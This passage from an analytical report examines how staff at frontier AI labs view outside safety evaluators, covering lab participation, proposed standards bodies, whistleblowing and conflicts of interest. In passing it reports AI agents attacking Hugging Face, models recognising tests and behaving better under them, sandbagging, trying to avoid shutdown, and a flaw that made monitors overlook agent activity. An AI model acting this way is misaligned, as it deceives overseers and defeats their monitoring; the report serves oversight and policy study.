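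Amazon, Microsoft, xAI and all the Chinese labs were absent, and METR doesn't explain why. Companies could withdraw without public notice, so any of these may never have been asked, may have declined or may have dropped out. The table compares participation with three other company actions. The safety policies come from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and the last column is based on Creative Collaboration's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to pre-release government AI model evaluations* (2026).

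| Company | In METR's 2026 risk report | Named by METR as a past partner | Published a frontier safety policy by December 2025 | Reported in May 2026 as giving the US government early access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | No | No | Yes | Yes |
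| xAI | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese labs | No | No | No | No |

xAI has therefore accepted some outside testing, though by a government office that has no statutory authority and fewer than 200 staff. Executives of Google, Meta and xAI's parent company also signed the White House accord in September, NPR reported.

### Hassabis's plan for a standards body

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a plan for outside testing, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July 2026. He proposed that the US set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Labs would at first volunteer their models for review "up to 30 days before release". Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before release in the US.

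The labs would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It could also encourage third-party auditors to help.

*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes the review period as at least 30 days, but Hassabis's phrase "up to" makes 30 days the maximum. A lab that handed over its model three days before release would therefore comply. The full 30 days contains about 21 working days, just over the 20 that an independent evaluation often needs, according to the AEF-1 standard.

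Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio wanted a precise timetable for making the scheme compulsory and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Other critics feared that a body funded by the labs would go easy on them, as FINRA's critics say it does with large brokerages. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted most of the board to be independent (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). That would help address the concern, but the body would still depend on the labs for money.

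In a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Nate Soares complained that Hassabis had no plan for handling a model that proved dangerous. That is too harsh, since Hassabis wanted the body he proposed to be able to block a release eventually and to coordinate a slowdown. But his plan would do little about models that are dangerous before release, as OpenAI's were when they attacked Hugging Face.

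The plan also reveals little about what Google DeepMind's staff think. Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other labs, but Axios did not report his employees' views. In August he stepped down as chief executive to become Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running the lab, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*. It is unclear whether Kavukcuoglu shares Hassabis's enthusiasm.

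### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

A year before Hassabis's essay, British politicians accused Google DeepMind of hiding who tested its models. Google had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part in its testing. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report and added a six-page model card about three weeks later. Google would not confirm to journalists whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model.

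In August 2025, the campaign group PauseAI UK organised an open letter, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which lists 63 signatories from the UK Parliament and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They asked Google DeepMind to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to say which outside testers examined each model and when.

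According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, Google DeepMind replied that the AI Security Institute and "other third-party testers" had checked Gemini 2.5. If so, the lab had let outsiders test the model but was reluctant to give details. The statement Nolan quotes didn't name the other testers or give dates.

PauseAI volunteers had emailed their representatives to ask for signatures, so the letter is evidence of public pressure, but it doesn't show whether the lab's own researchers wanted to publish more.

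### Google DeepMind's staff on evaluation

The 2023 GovAI survey is still the most direct evidence of what Google DeepMind's staff think. Its results imply that at least 10 of them supported third-party model audits. But these respondents were hand-picked specialists, and they answered before anyone had proposed putting an evaluator in their offices.

A few employees have since worked on evaluation methods. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to make test results for proprietary models more trustworthy. "Double-blind" presumably means that the lab can't see the questions and the evaluator can't see the inside of the model. This would stop a lab from preparing for the test, but it would reveal far less than an embedded assessment, since the evaluator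 would not meet staff or read their documents.

The three authors put their names to the project, which suggests they think outside testing is worth improving. But the announcement came from the company, and an employee could like this method because it keeps evaluators at a distance.

### Google staff and the Pentagon

Google's employees have been much more outspoken about military use of AI. In February 2026, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to drop their limits on domestic mass surveillance and on weapons that kill without human oversight. Anthropic refused, and employees of Google and OpenAI then signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own leaders to refuse as well.

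More than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed the open letter by the Thursday evening, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. The total soon passed 450, including almost 400 from Google (Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). The organisers, who said they had no ties to any AI company, verified that all the signers were current employees. About half of the signers gave their names.

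Google's signers were only about 0.2% of Alphabet's nearly 200,000 employees, but most of those employees don't work on AI, so the comparison with Pacing the Frontier is more useful. About twice as many Google employees signed the military letter as had signed that petition on its first day. At OpenAI, roughly six times as many signed the petition as the letter. The petition was safer to sign at OpenAI than at Google, which may explain part of the difference. Google employees also have a longer history of protesting military work. In 2018, thousands of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and Google abandoned the contract.

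The protest continued after Google agreed in April to let the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful purpose" on classified networks. More than 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, and Google DeepMind workers in the UK asked the company to recognise two unions (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). One union said 98% of its members at the lab who voted had backed the bid, but it did not poll other employees. Google rejected the request and offered talks (Morningstar, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*).

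The unions also asked for an independent ethics oversight body, which is probably the closest Google DeepMind's staff have come to an organised demand for outside scrutiny. But such a body would judge how Google's technology is used, and could reject a military contract without testing a model. A researcher who supported the bid told Nolan that employees wanted "a seat at the table" in ethics reviews, deployment decisions or on Alphabet's board. That would give staff power, which they might not want to share with an evaluator.

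Alex Turner went further and resigned from Google. Mowshowitz's post covers Turner's account of trying, and failing, to stop the Pentagon deal.

Google employees are evidently willing to criticise the company in public when they care enough about an issue, so general fear is a poor explanation for their silence about evaluators. More likely, few of them have a grievance, because Google took part in METR's exercise and says it already lets outsiders test its models. Fear could still matter for the small group who deal with evaluators. About half the signers of the military letter hid their names, and an anonymous critic is easier to identify among a dozen colleagues than among hundreds.

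### Meta

Meta's participation in METR's exercise was a considerable change from 2025. That year, AI safety researchers criticised its model card for Llama 4, which was about as thin as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the following spring, Meta was showing METR its best internal model and the model's unedited reasoning. A company can work with an evaluator even if its chief executive dislikes how rivals talk about risk, as Mark Zuckerberg's complaint about "doom" a few months later shows.

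There is much less public evidence about Meta's staff. Dawn Song's comment on Pacing the Frontier is the most relevant statement by a named employee, though it wasn't specifically about outside evaluators. The employees who helped METR probably have more definite opinions, but METR did not publish any.

Meta's staff will organise against management on other subjects. In April 2026, the company began recording employees' mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screenshots to train AI agents. About 1,600 employees eventually signed a petition against this (Fortune, 2026), compared with the 62 who had signed Pacing the Frontier by the end of its first day.

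Meta's tracking affected employees personally, which an evaluation usually does not. An embedded assessment might affect them personally if the evaluators could read internal messages. An employee who objected to Meta recording their screen could reasonably object to that too, or could feel more comfortable with an evaluator than with their employer. It is unclear from the petition which reaction would be more common.

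### xAI

Most of the public criticism of safety at xAI has come from employees of rival labs or former xAI staff. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, shortly after an earlier version of the chatbot had praised Hitler. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of a safety report "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly (Nolan, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, 2025). Another critic acknowledged working for a competitor but said "it’s not about competition" (Al-Sibai, *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified*).

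Rivals have an interest in making xAI look bad, but anyone could check that the system card was missing. It was harder to establish whether xAI had tested the model. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

Hendrycks later described xAI more favorably, saying that after the antisemitic posts it had introduced more checks and delays before updates, and that Elon Musk took safety more seriously than his peers did (Observer's *Meet the Researcher Elon Musk Pays $1 a Year to Safeguard A.I* (2025)). xAI pays Hendrycks $1 a year, so money is unlikely to have influenced him much. But as an adviser who works closely with Musk, he is neither an independent evaluator nor a typical employee.

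Two former employees who spoke anonymously to The Verge disagreed with him. Futurism reported that one called safety a "dead org" at xAI, and the other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk saw safety as a form of censorship. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who had led research and safety efforts, publicly thanked Musk when leaving in February 2026 (Nolan's *X-odus*, 2026). Ba may have been happier there, or more careful because he was speaking under his own name.

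In a lawsuit reported in Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), former xAI engineer Devin Kim alleges that he repeatedly told his supervisors the company was neglecting safety. He says xAI fired him in September 2025, before he could give a planned presentation on the subject to its leaders. If a court agrees with him, xAI's remaining staff would have good reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator.

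These complaints are all about safety work inside xAI. None of the former employees is on record as wanting outside evaluators, though anyone who thought the company had no working safety team might well have welcomed them.

The evidence that Musk supports embedded evaluators is a three-word post on X. He wrote "Dario is right" after Dario Amodei published his essay in September 2026, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026). Unlike Sam Altman, he didn't promise to admit evaluators or specify which of Amodei's proposals he agreed with. His support in 2024 for SB 1047, which would have required audits, was more concrete.

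Musk prefers that labs check each other. In July 2026 he suggested giving competitors a week or two of early access to new models, with the government stepping in only if a company ignored a problem (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). He repeated the idea in September and wanted to include three or four Chinese companies. His rivals had not agreed to it, according to StartupCafe's *Elon Musk cere ca OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta şi marile companii chineze*.

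Lab staff might be more supportive than outsiders of labs testing each other's models, as they were in the GovAI survey. This would let a researcher like Marks test Grok himself. But a competitor might exaggerate a flaw to delay a rival's product, or overlook one in the hope that the rival would do the same. xAI doesn't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, through which other large labs already share information about threats, so it would have less existing cooperation to build on.

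### Chinese labs

The surveys, letters and evaluations that provide evidence about Western labs include little about Chinese ones. Neither the GovAI survey nor AIWI's current one covers a Chinese company. Pacing the Frontier was a request to the US government, so a DeepSeek employee would have had little reason to sign it and perhaps good reason not to.

Low scores for Chinese companies are also hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave DeepSeek and Zhipu AI failing grades, but cautioned that it graded them on self-governance and information-sharing, which are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. China already regulated advanced AI, so its companies relied less on voluntary commitments. Engineers there might consider outside testing the state's job and see no need for a nonprofit like METR.

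Musk thought China would probably agree to his plan for mutual testing. He may be right about the government or the companies, but the views of the engineers who would have to hand over the models are unknown.

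## Reasons staff have to support or resist outside evaluators

Staff at frontier labs who object to outside evaluation mostly object to what evaluators may see or publish. No named employee seems to have argued publicly that outsiders should never test their lab's models. Outside authors have suggested other objections that labs might have. Some of these probably match what lawyers and executives at the labs think, but they are guesses about other people's motives.

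| Reason | For or against | Who has given it | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators could leak trade secrets | Against | Named staff | Access and publication |
| Evaluators' records could be used in court | Against | Outside authors, unnamed workshop participants | Access and publication |
| Evaluations take staff time and delay releases | Against | Anthropic as a company, outside authors | Scope and timing |
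| Tests measure risk poorly | Against | Named staff | Evaluation itself |
| Too few outsiders know enough | Against | Named staff, the labs' industry body | Particular evaluators |
| Rivals may escape scrutiny | Against | Outside authors | Voluntary evaluation |
| Talking to evaluators could cost someone a job or equity | Against | Former staff, outside authors | Contact with evaluators |
| Outsiders find faults that insiders miss | For | OpenAI as a company, outside authors | Evaluation itself |
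| A published finding helps safety staff win arguments | For | No staff on record | Publication |
| Credible checks let a lab prove its claims | For | Chief executives, outside authors | Independence |
| Shared rules relieve competitive pressure | For | Named staff, mostly about the pace of AI | Compulsory evaluation |
| Managers can't be left to check themselves | For | Named current and former staff | Evaluation itself |

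### Trade secrets

Staff have acted more clearly on the fear of exposing secrets to competitors than on any other objection. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended his company's heavy redactions of METR's November report by arguing that the redacted evidence would help competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations at Anthropic and OpenAI, who described a related worry that evaluators working inside one lab could take its secrets to another.

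One of them said the parties were discussing two safeguards, which would let lab employees observe the embedded team at work and bar evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. An observer might prevent careless leaks, but an engineer is less likely to criticise a manager while another employee listens. The second safeguard would be a problem because there are so few evaluators. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and it has worked inside both companies. If the rule applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between them.

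Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators use company laptops, work away from unrelated projects and let a lawyer review their notes. They also recommend cooling-off periods for former evaluators, like the year that some senior American bank examiners must wait before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. With strict enough rules, an evaluator could be less of a risk than an employee, who may be able to move straight to a rival. This should reassure staff who worry only about outsiders. But long waits would put off recruits, and evaluators would still remember what they learned afterward.

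These measures also don't settle what an evaluator may publish. Someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that evaluators may need information to judge risk that labs consider crucial intellectual property. If a lab built a model whose reasoning people could not read, its design would be both a valuable secret and an important safety finding. Even a narrow right to redact might let the lab remove the details. The evaluator could say the redaction mattered, but readers couldn't judge how much.

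Evaluators also need to keep some information private, including some of their test questions, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot is one attempt to protect both the lab's and the evaluator's information.

### Lawsuits

The fear of lawsuits is much harder to trace to particular staff. Participants in GovAI's 2023 workshop raised it without attribution, and Charnock and colleagues attribute it to developers in general. Their example is an evaluator who discovers that a monitoring system missed unauthorised activity by AI agents, although the company had assured the public that the system worked.

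The best evidence that anyone acts on this fear is the legal restrictions on what evaluators publish. OpenAI's legal team had to approve what METR wrote about GPT-5.6 Sol, and Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. But both restrictions could equally be meant to protect trade secrets.

A contract can require evaluators to tell the lab if a court demands their notes, and to ask the court to keep the notes confidential, though the court may refuse. It can also include a safe harbour, in which the lab promises not to sue evaluators for work within the agreed scope, but this protects only the evaluators. Charnock and colleagues accept that labs will largely have to live with the legal risk, because an assessment is only worth having if it can uncover wrongdoing.

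Keeping evaluators out would do little to protect a lab from lawsuits. California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites 80 incidents, and METR's investigation at the company covered only one of them, so most of the state's evidence probably came from other sources.

### Staff time and delayed releases

Anthropic complained about the engineering support its early work with METR required. There is better evidence that labs protect their release dates. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. But executives probably set those schedules, so the short notice is poor evidence of what engineers want.

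Charnock and colleagues recommend standard contracts and a company liaison who coordinates the assessment to save time. They note that much of the preparation, such as vetting people and issuing laptops, resembles what a company does for any new employee. Early pilots could save more time if the lab ran the evaluator's tests on its own unfinished models, but the evaluator would have to trust the lab to run them properly.

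A liaison saves colleagues' time but may control whom the evaluator meets. The job can also be risky, as Tomek Korbak's dismissal from OpenAI suggests.

Incidents also take up staff time. OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face break-in "temporarily slowed model development" and caused great cost and delays to its research. An outside evaluator might not have prevented the break-in, but catching even a few such failures early could save more time than the assessment takes.

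### Doubts about the tests

Dan Selsam of OpenAI and Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google have questioned whether tests can show how a model will behave when it matters. This is the only common objection to evaluation itself, and evaluators largely share it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the test's specific settings. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt as admitting, after he had investigated the Hugging Face attack, that there were no good approaches for overseeing many agents working together.

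Models are also getting better at detecting tests, and may behave better when they detect one than they otherwise would. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3, which mentioned that it might be under evaluation 2% of the time early in one stage of training and more than 20% later.

There is no sign that staff have turned evaluators away because models can recognise tests. That would be an odd reason, since the lab's own tests have the same weakness. In *All Governances Papers*, Apollo Research argues that evaluators need deeper access to models that can recognise tests. OpenAI has let several outside testers read models' chain of thought, which helped them spot sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance on a test. Embedded evaluators can also look at what a model did during ordinary work, when it had fewer cues that it was being tested.

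The tests have some value. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. That is reassuring about one of the worst dangers, though only for current models.

### Doubts about the testers

Sam Bowman of Anthropic supported outside evaluation in 2024 but thought there were too few good evaluators. In early summer 2025, he took part in an exercise in which researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that each lab used its own tests for behaviour such as flattering users, helping people do harm and trying to avoid being shut down. The exercise shows that some staff will accept scrutiny from people whose expertise they respect, even competitors. It covered only public models, so the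 labs did not have to expose their most sensitive work.

The labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, also thinks qualified outsiders are scarce. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how member companies use outsiders to confirm the lab's own results, test a model by different methods, and supply expertise the lab lacks. The Forum holds that this work can complement internal safety processes but not replace them, and that assessors should receive only the information they need, after showing that they can protect it. Labs decide when to involve them and how deeply.

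By contrast, Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have access to relevant information by default and to get a specific reason for every refusal. The Frontier Model Forum also accepts that sufficiently independent people inside a lab could do some of the open-ended testing. An internal team may do this well, but it works for the company whose claims it is checking.

The Forum published its position seven months before METR first worked inside Anthropic, and Anthropic has since gone further than the Forum recommends. The Forum also represents companies, so its caution may not reflect what their researchers think.

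Outside evaluators lack knowledge partly because their access is limited. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluations can be less rigorous because evaluators often get little information and time. During three weeks inside Anthropic, METR found that changing one setting made the company's systems mislabel AI agents' activity, which made the monitors much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. It could find the flaw because Anthropic had let it learn how the systems worked.

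Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with different certificates for different specialities, and teams drawn from several organisations. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop, planned for July, on what qualifications and independence evaluators should have. Funding is also increasing. CNBC reports that METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

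Developing experts without ties to the labs takes time. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. A lab that insists on expertise may therefore get an evaluator whose independence others doubt.

### Rivals that escape scrutiny

Charnock and colleagues fear that the risks of volunteering for outside evaluation could deter labs while their rivals stay out, but no staff member seems to have publicly given this as a reason to refuse evaluators. The closest example is Pacing the Frontier, whose signers complained of "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They were writing about the speed of AI development, and a lab can admit an evaluator without slowing down. Dario Amodei admitted one without waiting for competitors.

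Someone who worries about rivals might resist voluntary evaluation but support a law that applied to everyone. Francesca Surraco's call for binding rules would fit that view. OpenAI says it would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments. According to CNBC, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters that he had met a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act to support one of the bill's main provisions. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the bill in July 2026. Under it, the government would license independent verification organisations to check whether AI companies meet safety criteria.

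Anthropic backed two California bills on outside evaluators in August. OpenAI formally endorsed them in September, on the day Governor Newsom signed them, too late to affect the outcome. OpenAI's lobbying for the federal bill is somewhat better evidence of support, but only of the company's support, not its staff's.

An American law might not cover Chinese labs, so it would only partly relieve the pressure. It could also fail if evaluators compete for the labs' business. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which helped draft parts of the FRONTIER Act, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators might start "rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their clients.

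### Jobs and equity

After OpenAI dismissed him, Mikita Balesni wrote in a post quoted by CNBC that former colleagues had told him they were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones "for messages to us and third parties". His account is second-hand, and OpenAI disputed his description, but it is more convincing than a general complaint about the company's culture because he describes a specific fear that would keep people away from evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks the dismissals may make staff even more cautious now that OpenAI also restricts which employees its assessors can talk to.

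Equity can discourage staff from supporting outside evaluators in two ways. OpenAI's old exit agreements threatened the equity of people who criticised the company after leaving. Even without such a threat, an employee with a large stake loses money if an evaluator's report lowers the company's value. It is unclear how often this affects what people say. Jacob Coxon was willing to give up his unvested equity, but most people in his position keep theirs.

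Few remedies have been proposed besides the clear rules that the three dismissed researchers asked for. Charnock and colleagues want contracts to protect evaluators who report serious dangers to the authorities, but these contracts wouldn't protect an employee who confides in an evaluator. Evaluators could reduce that risk by talking to many people, so that no single interview stands out. None of these measures removes the financial motive to keep quiet.

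### Faults that insiders miss

The best-documented reason to support outside evaluators is that they find problems. In July 2025, security experts from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer, and found two new security flaws, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The experts first thought the flaws could not be exploited, but then combined them with a method for hijacking AI agents to create an attack that worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

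OpenAI now says it is embedding assessors partly because it hopes they will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", according to ITPro. How staff respond to a finding is better evidence of their attitude than such statements. When METR told Anthropic about a bug that left some AI agents' work unmonitored, the company fixed it in less than 24 hours. The engineers evidently took the finding seriously, though they may have resented the visit.

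Lab staff also find serious faults themselves. OpenAI built a system to scan its past training runs and found that some of the AI graders had been able to read models' chain of thought, a risk METR had asked Anthropic about in 2025. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that Anthropic had made a similar mistake, exposing the reasoning of three models in 8% of training episodes. In OpenAI's case, outsiders checked the company's analysis of how much harm the mistake had done.

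### Arguments inside and outside the lab

Safety staff who have lost an argument with their managers may support outside evaluators because a published finding could help their case. This is an inference, since no employee seems to have given it as a reason. It fits the case of two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack, because an outside report with the same warning would have been harder to ignore.

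Charnock and colleagues would strengthen this effect by having companies publish which recommendations they accept and why they reject the others, and by sending serious unresolved concerns to the board. But a lab can keep an awkward subject out of the agreed scope, as OpenAI did when it excluded its safeguards from METR's investigation. A reassuring report can also weaken the position of safety staff. A manager could answer a worried researcher by citing METR's conclusion that the overall risk is low, even if METR reached it for different reasons from the company's.

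Executives more often argue that outside checks make their public claims believable. Brundage and colleagues explain that a lab can't publish everything, because many details are legitimately secret or take an expert to interpret. Customers, investors and insurers therefore need someone who has seen the evidence and can vouch for it. Companies have wanted outside checks before. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how more than 20 German entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. The association became the first TÜV, one of the organisations that now inspect German cars.

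An outside evaluation does much less to reassure people outside the lab if the lab keeps too much control over it. They have little reason to be reassured by a report that the lab could have blocked, and Anthropic can still block reports from evaluators that are new to it.

### Distrust of managers and of the evaluators they choose

Staff who distrust their managers have reason to want outside scrutiny. The Right to Warn signers did not believe that labs could govern themselves, and some lab employees have reportedly donated to AVERI. Staff can also distrust an evaluator because their managers chose it. Someone who objects to Accenture's business ties with Anthropic, or to OpenAI's list of approved interviewees, may want more scrutiny than the company offers.

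METR has faced this kind of criticism too. According to NPR, it has disclosed that it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab staff, and that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with lab employees. METR now has a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs the skills it needs against possible bias.

Evaluators have set their own conditions for independence. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the AEF-1 standard, including METR, Transluce, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. SecureBio explains how it applies the standard:

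- It sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, but payment never depends on the results, and it discloses any funding.
- It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports.
- It asks for a version of the model without safety training, and reports any lack of access that affected its work.
- Companies can ask it to remove confidential business information but not unfavourable results. It says whether any redactions affect its conclusions.

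SecureBio also keeps a secret set of test questions and compares how models do on those with how they do on its other questions. It forbids companies to train models on its tests.

More than 200 researchers have signed the evaluators' letter on embedded work, which also asks for broad access and protection from retaliation. These conditions would address many complaints about who controls a report, but they would do less about financial conflicts of interest. Koivula and Tlaie warn that an evaluator may rely on one company's contracts, or employ former lab staff who still own shares in that lab. They cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and overlooked signs of fraud.

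Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms, so that labs can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between labs and auditors. Pooled or government funding, which Anthropic favours in the long term, would remove the need to please a client, but even a well-funded evaluator would still need the lab's permission for access. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Daniel Kokotajlo wants the law to require third-party evaluations and specify how extensive they must be, which would make evaluators less dependent on labs' goodwill.

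## Explanations for the differences between labs

Staff at several labs give similar reasons for and against outside evaluators. Yet Anthropic's employees signed the Pacing the Frontier petition at about three times the rate of OpenAI's, and METR has deeper access at Anthropic than at any other lab. The table compares five labs, using signature counts from the petition's first day. Some of the disputes it lists were not about evaluators.

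| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff signatures | 9.8% of staff | 3.3% of staff | Probably under 1.9% | 62 people, rate unclear | None reported |
| Evaluator access | METR sees roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Four assessors, each with a narrow subject | METR examined its best internal model in early 2026 | Same as Google DeepMind | Early access for the US government |
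| Who staff may talk to | METR, with exceptions for some secrets | For Apollo, people on an approved list | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Whistleblowing policy | Public for breaches of its safety policy | Public | Only a general code of conduct is public | Summary public | Not public |
| Known reprisals or disputes | None known | Exit agreements, dismissals in 2024 and 2026 | Engineer says he lost his job for protesting against military work, which Google disputes | Enforces a non-disparagement agreement against a former director | Former engineer is suing over his dismissal |
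| Quality of evidence | Good on access, weak on opinion | Good on disputes, weak on opinion | A small survey from 2023 | Thin | Very thin, mostly from former staff and rivals |

Most of the public record is about Anthropic and OpenAI because evaluators have worked inside both and published what happened. Less has been published about Google DeepMind and Meta, but this doesn't show that their staff are content.

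### Recruitment and founding purpose

Former OpenAI safety staff founded Anthropic, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. If a lab's original purpose shaped its employees' views, Anthropic's staff, including those outside the safety teams, should have been unusually supportive of independent evaluation from the start. Recruiters and salespeople at Anthropic did sign the petition. But in 2024 METR complained that labs, including Anthropic, were too reluctant to share access.

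Other labs also started with high ideals. OpenAI began as a nonprofit. xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023, with the stated purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society", but gave up that status 13 months later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). A lab's founding document is therefore a poor guide to how it later treats outsiders.

Anthropic's founders are also a tiny fraction of its workforce. The data company Zeki estimates that the lab's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year, compared with 97% at OpenAI and 27% at Google DeepMind (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). At that rate, at least 60% of Anthropic's researchers and engineers would have joined within the past year. The founding purpose can explain these employees' views only if it influenced who applied, whom Anthropic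 hired or what they learned there.

Anthropic's commitment to safety probably influenced some of the people who joined it. Fortune (2025) suggested that it had attracted some top engineers, such as Jan Leike, who criticised OpenAI's priorities when he left. But when five current and former Google DeepMind staff told Nolan why colleagues were leaving, they mentioned large pay offers, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and shares in companies that had not yet gone public, but not safety. Someone who joined Anthropic for the shares might have no opinion about independent evaluators such as METR.

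### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to an organisation that is getting worse, leaving ("exit") and trying to change things from inside ("voice"). Loyalty makes people stay longer, which gives voice more time to work. Hirschman warned that those who care most about quality may leave first, which deprives the organisation of its best critics.

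Hirschman's account fits OpenAI's experience in 2024 well. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left the company as of that May. Four of them, Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Cullen O'Keefe, appear not to have signed the letter to reinstate Sam Altman. So at least some of the people who had resisted pressure from colleagues were gone within six months. The account fits Aschenbrenner less well, because OpenAI dismissed him.

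Some critics of OpenAI moved to Anthropic. Leike and Daniel Ziegler both signed Pacing the Frontier while at Anthropic, according to the list saved by akrolsmir. Ziegler is apparently the former OpenAI researcher who had signed the Right to Warn letter. Their moves raised support at Anthropic and lowered it at OpenAI without changing the total across the industry.

Moves from OpenAI to Anthropic are unlikely to explain most of the gap in signing rates. On Andrew Trask's figures, about 250 signers would have to move back to OpenAI for both labs to have the same rate, 5.6%. That is nearly half of Anthropic's signers, but only a handful are publicly known to have come from OpenAI. There are certainly more, since journalists don't report where most staff go, but 250 seems too many.

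People who care about safety also move in other directions. John Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024 and joined Thinking Machines six months later. Lilian Weng, who had led safety work at OpenAI, also went to Thinking Machines, but Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) cites a report that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI that improves itself. Of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If they brought strong support for evaluators to their new labs, Meta should have gained almost as much support as Anthropic.

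Anthropic also loses few people. Zeki found that Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left in 2025. The ratio was 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta, and about 2 at Google DeepMind in the third quarter of 2026. This could mean Anthropic's staff are loyal in Hirschman's sense and prefer to argue from inside. It could equally mean they were waiting for the company to go public.

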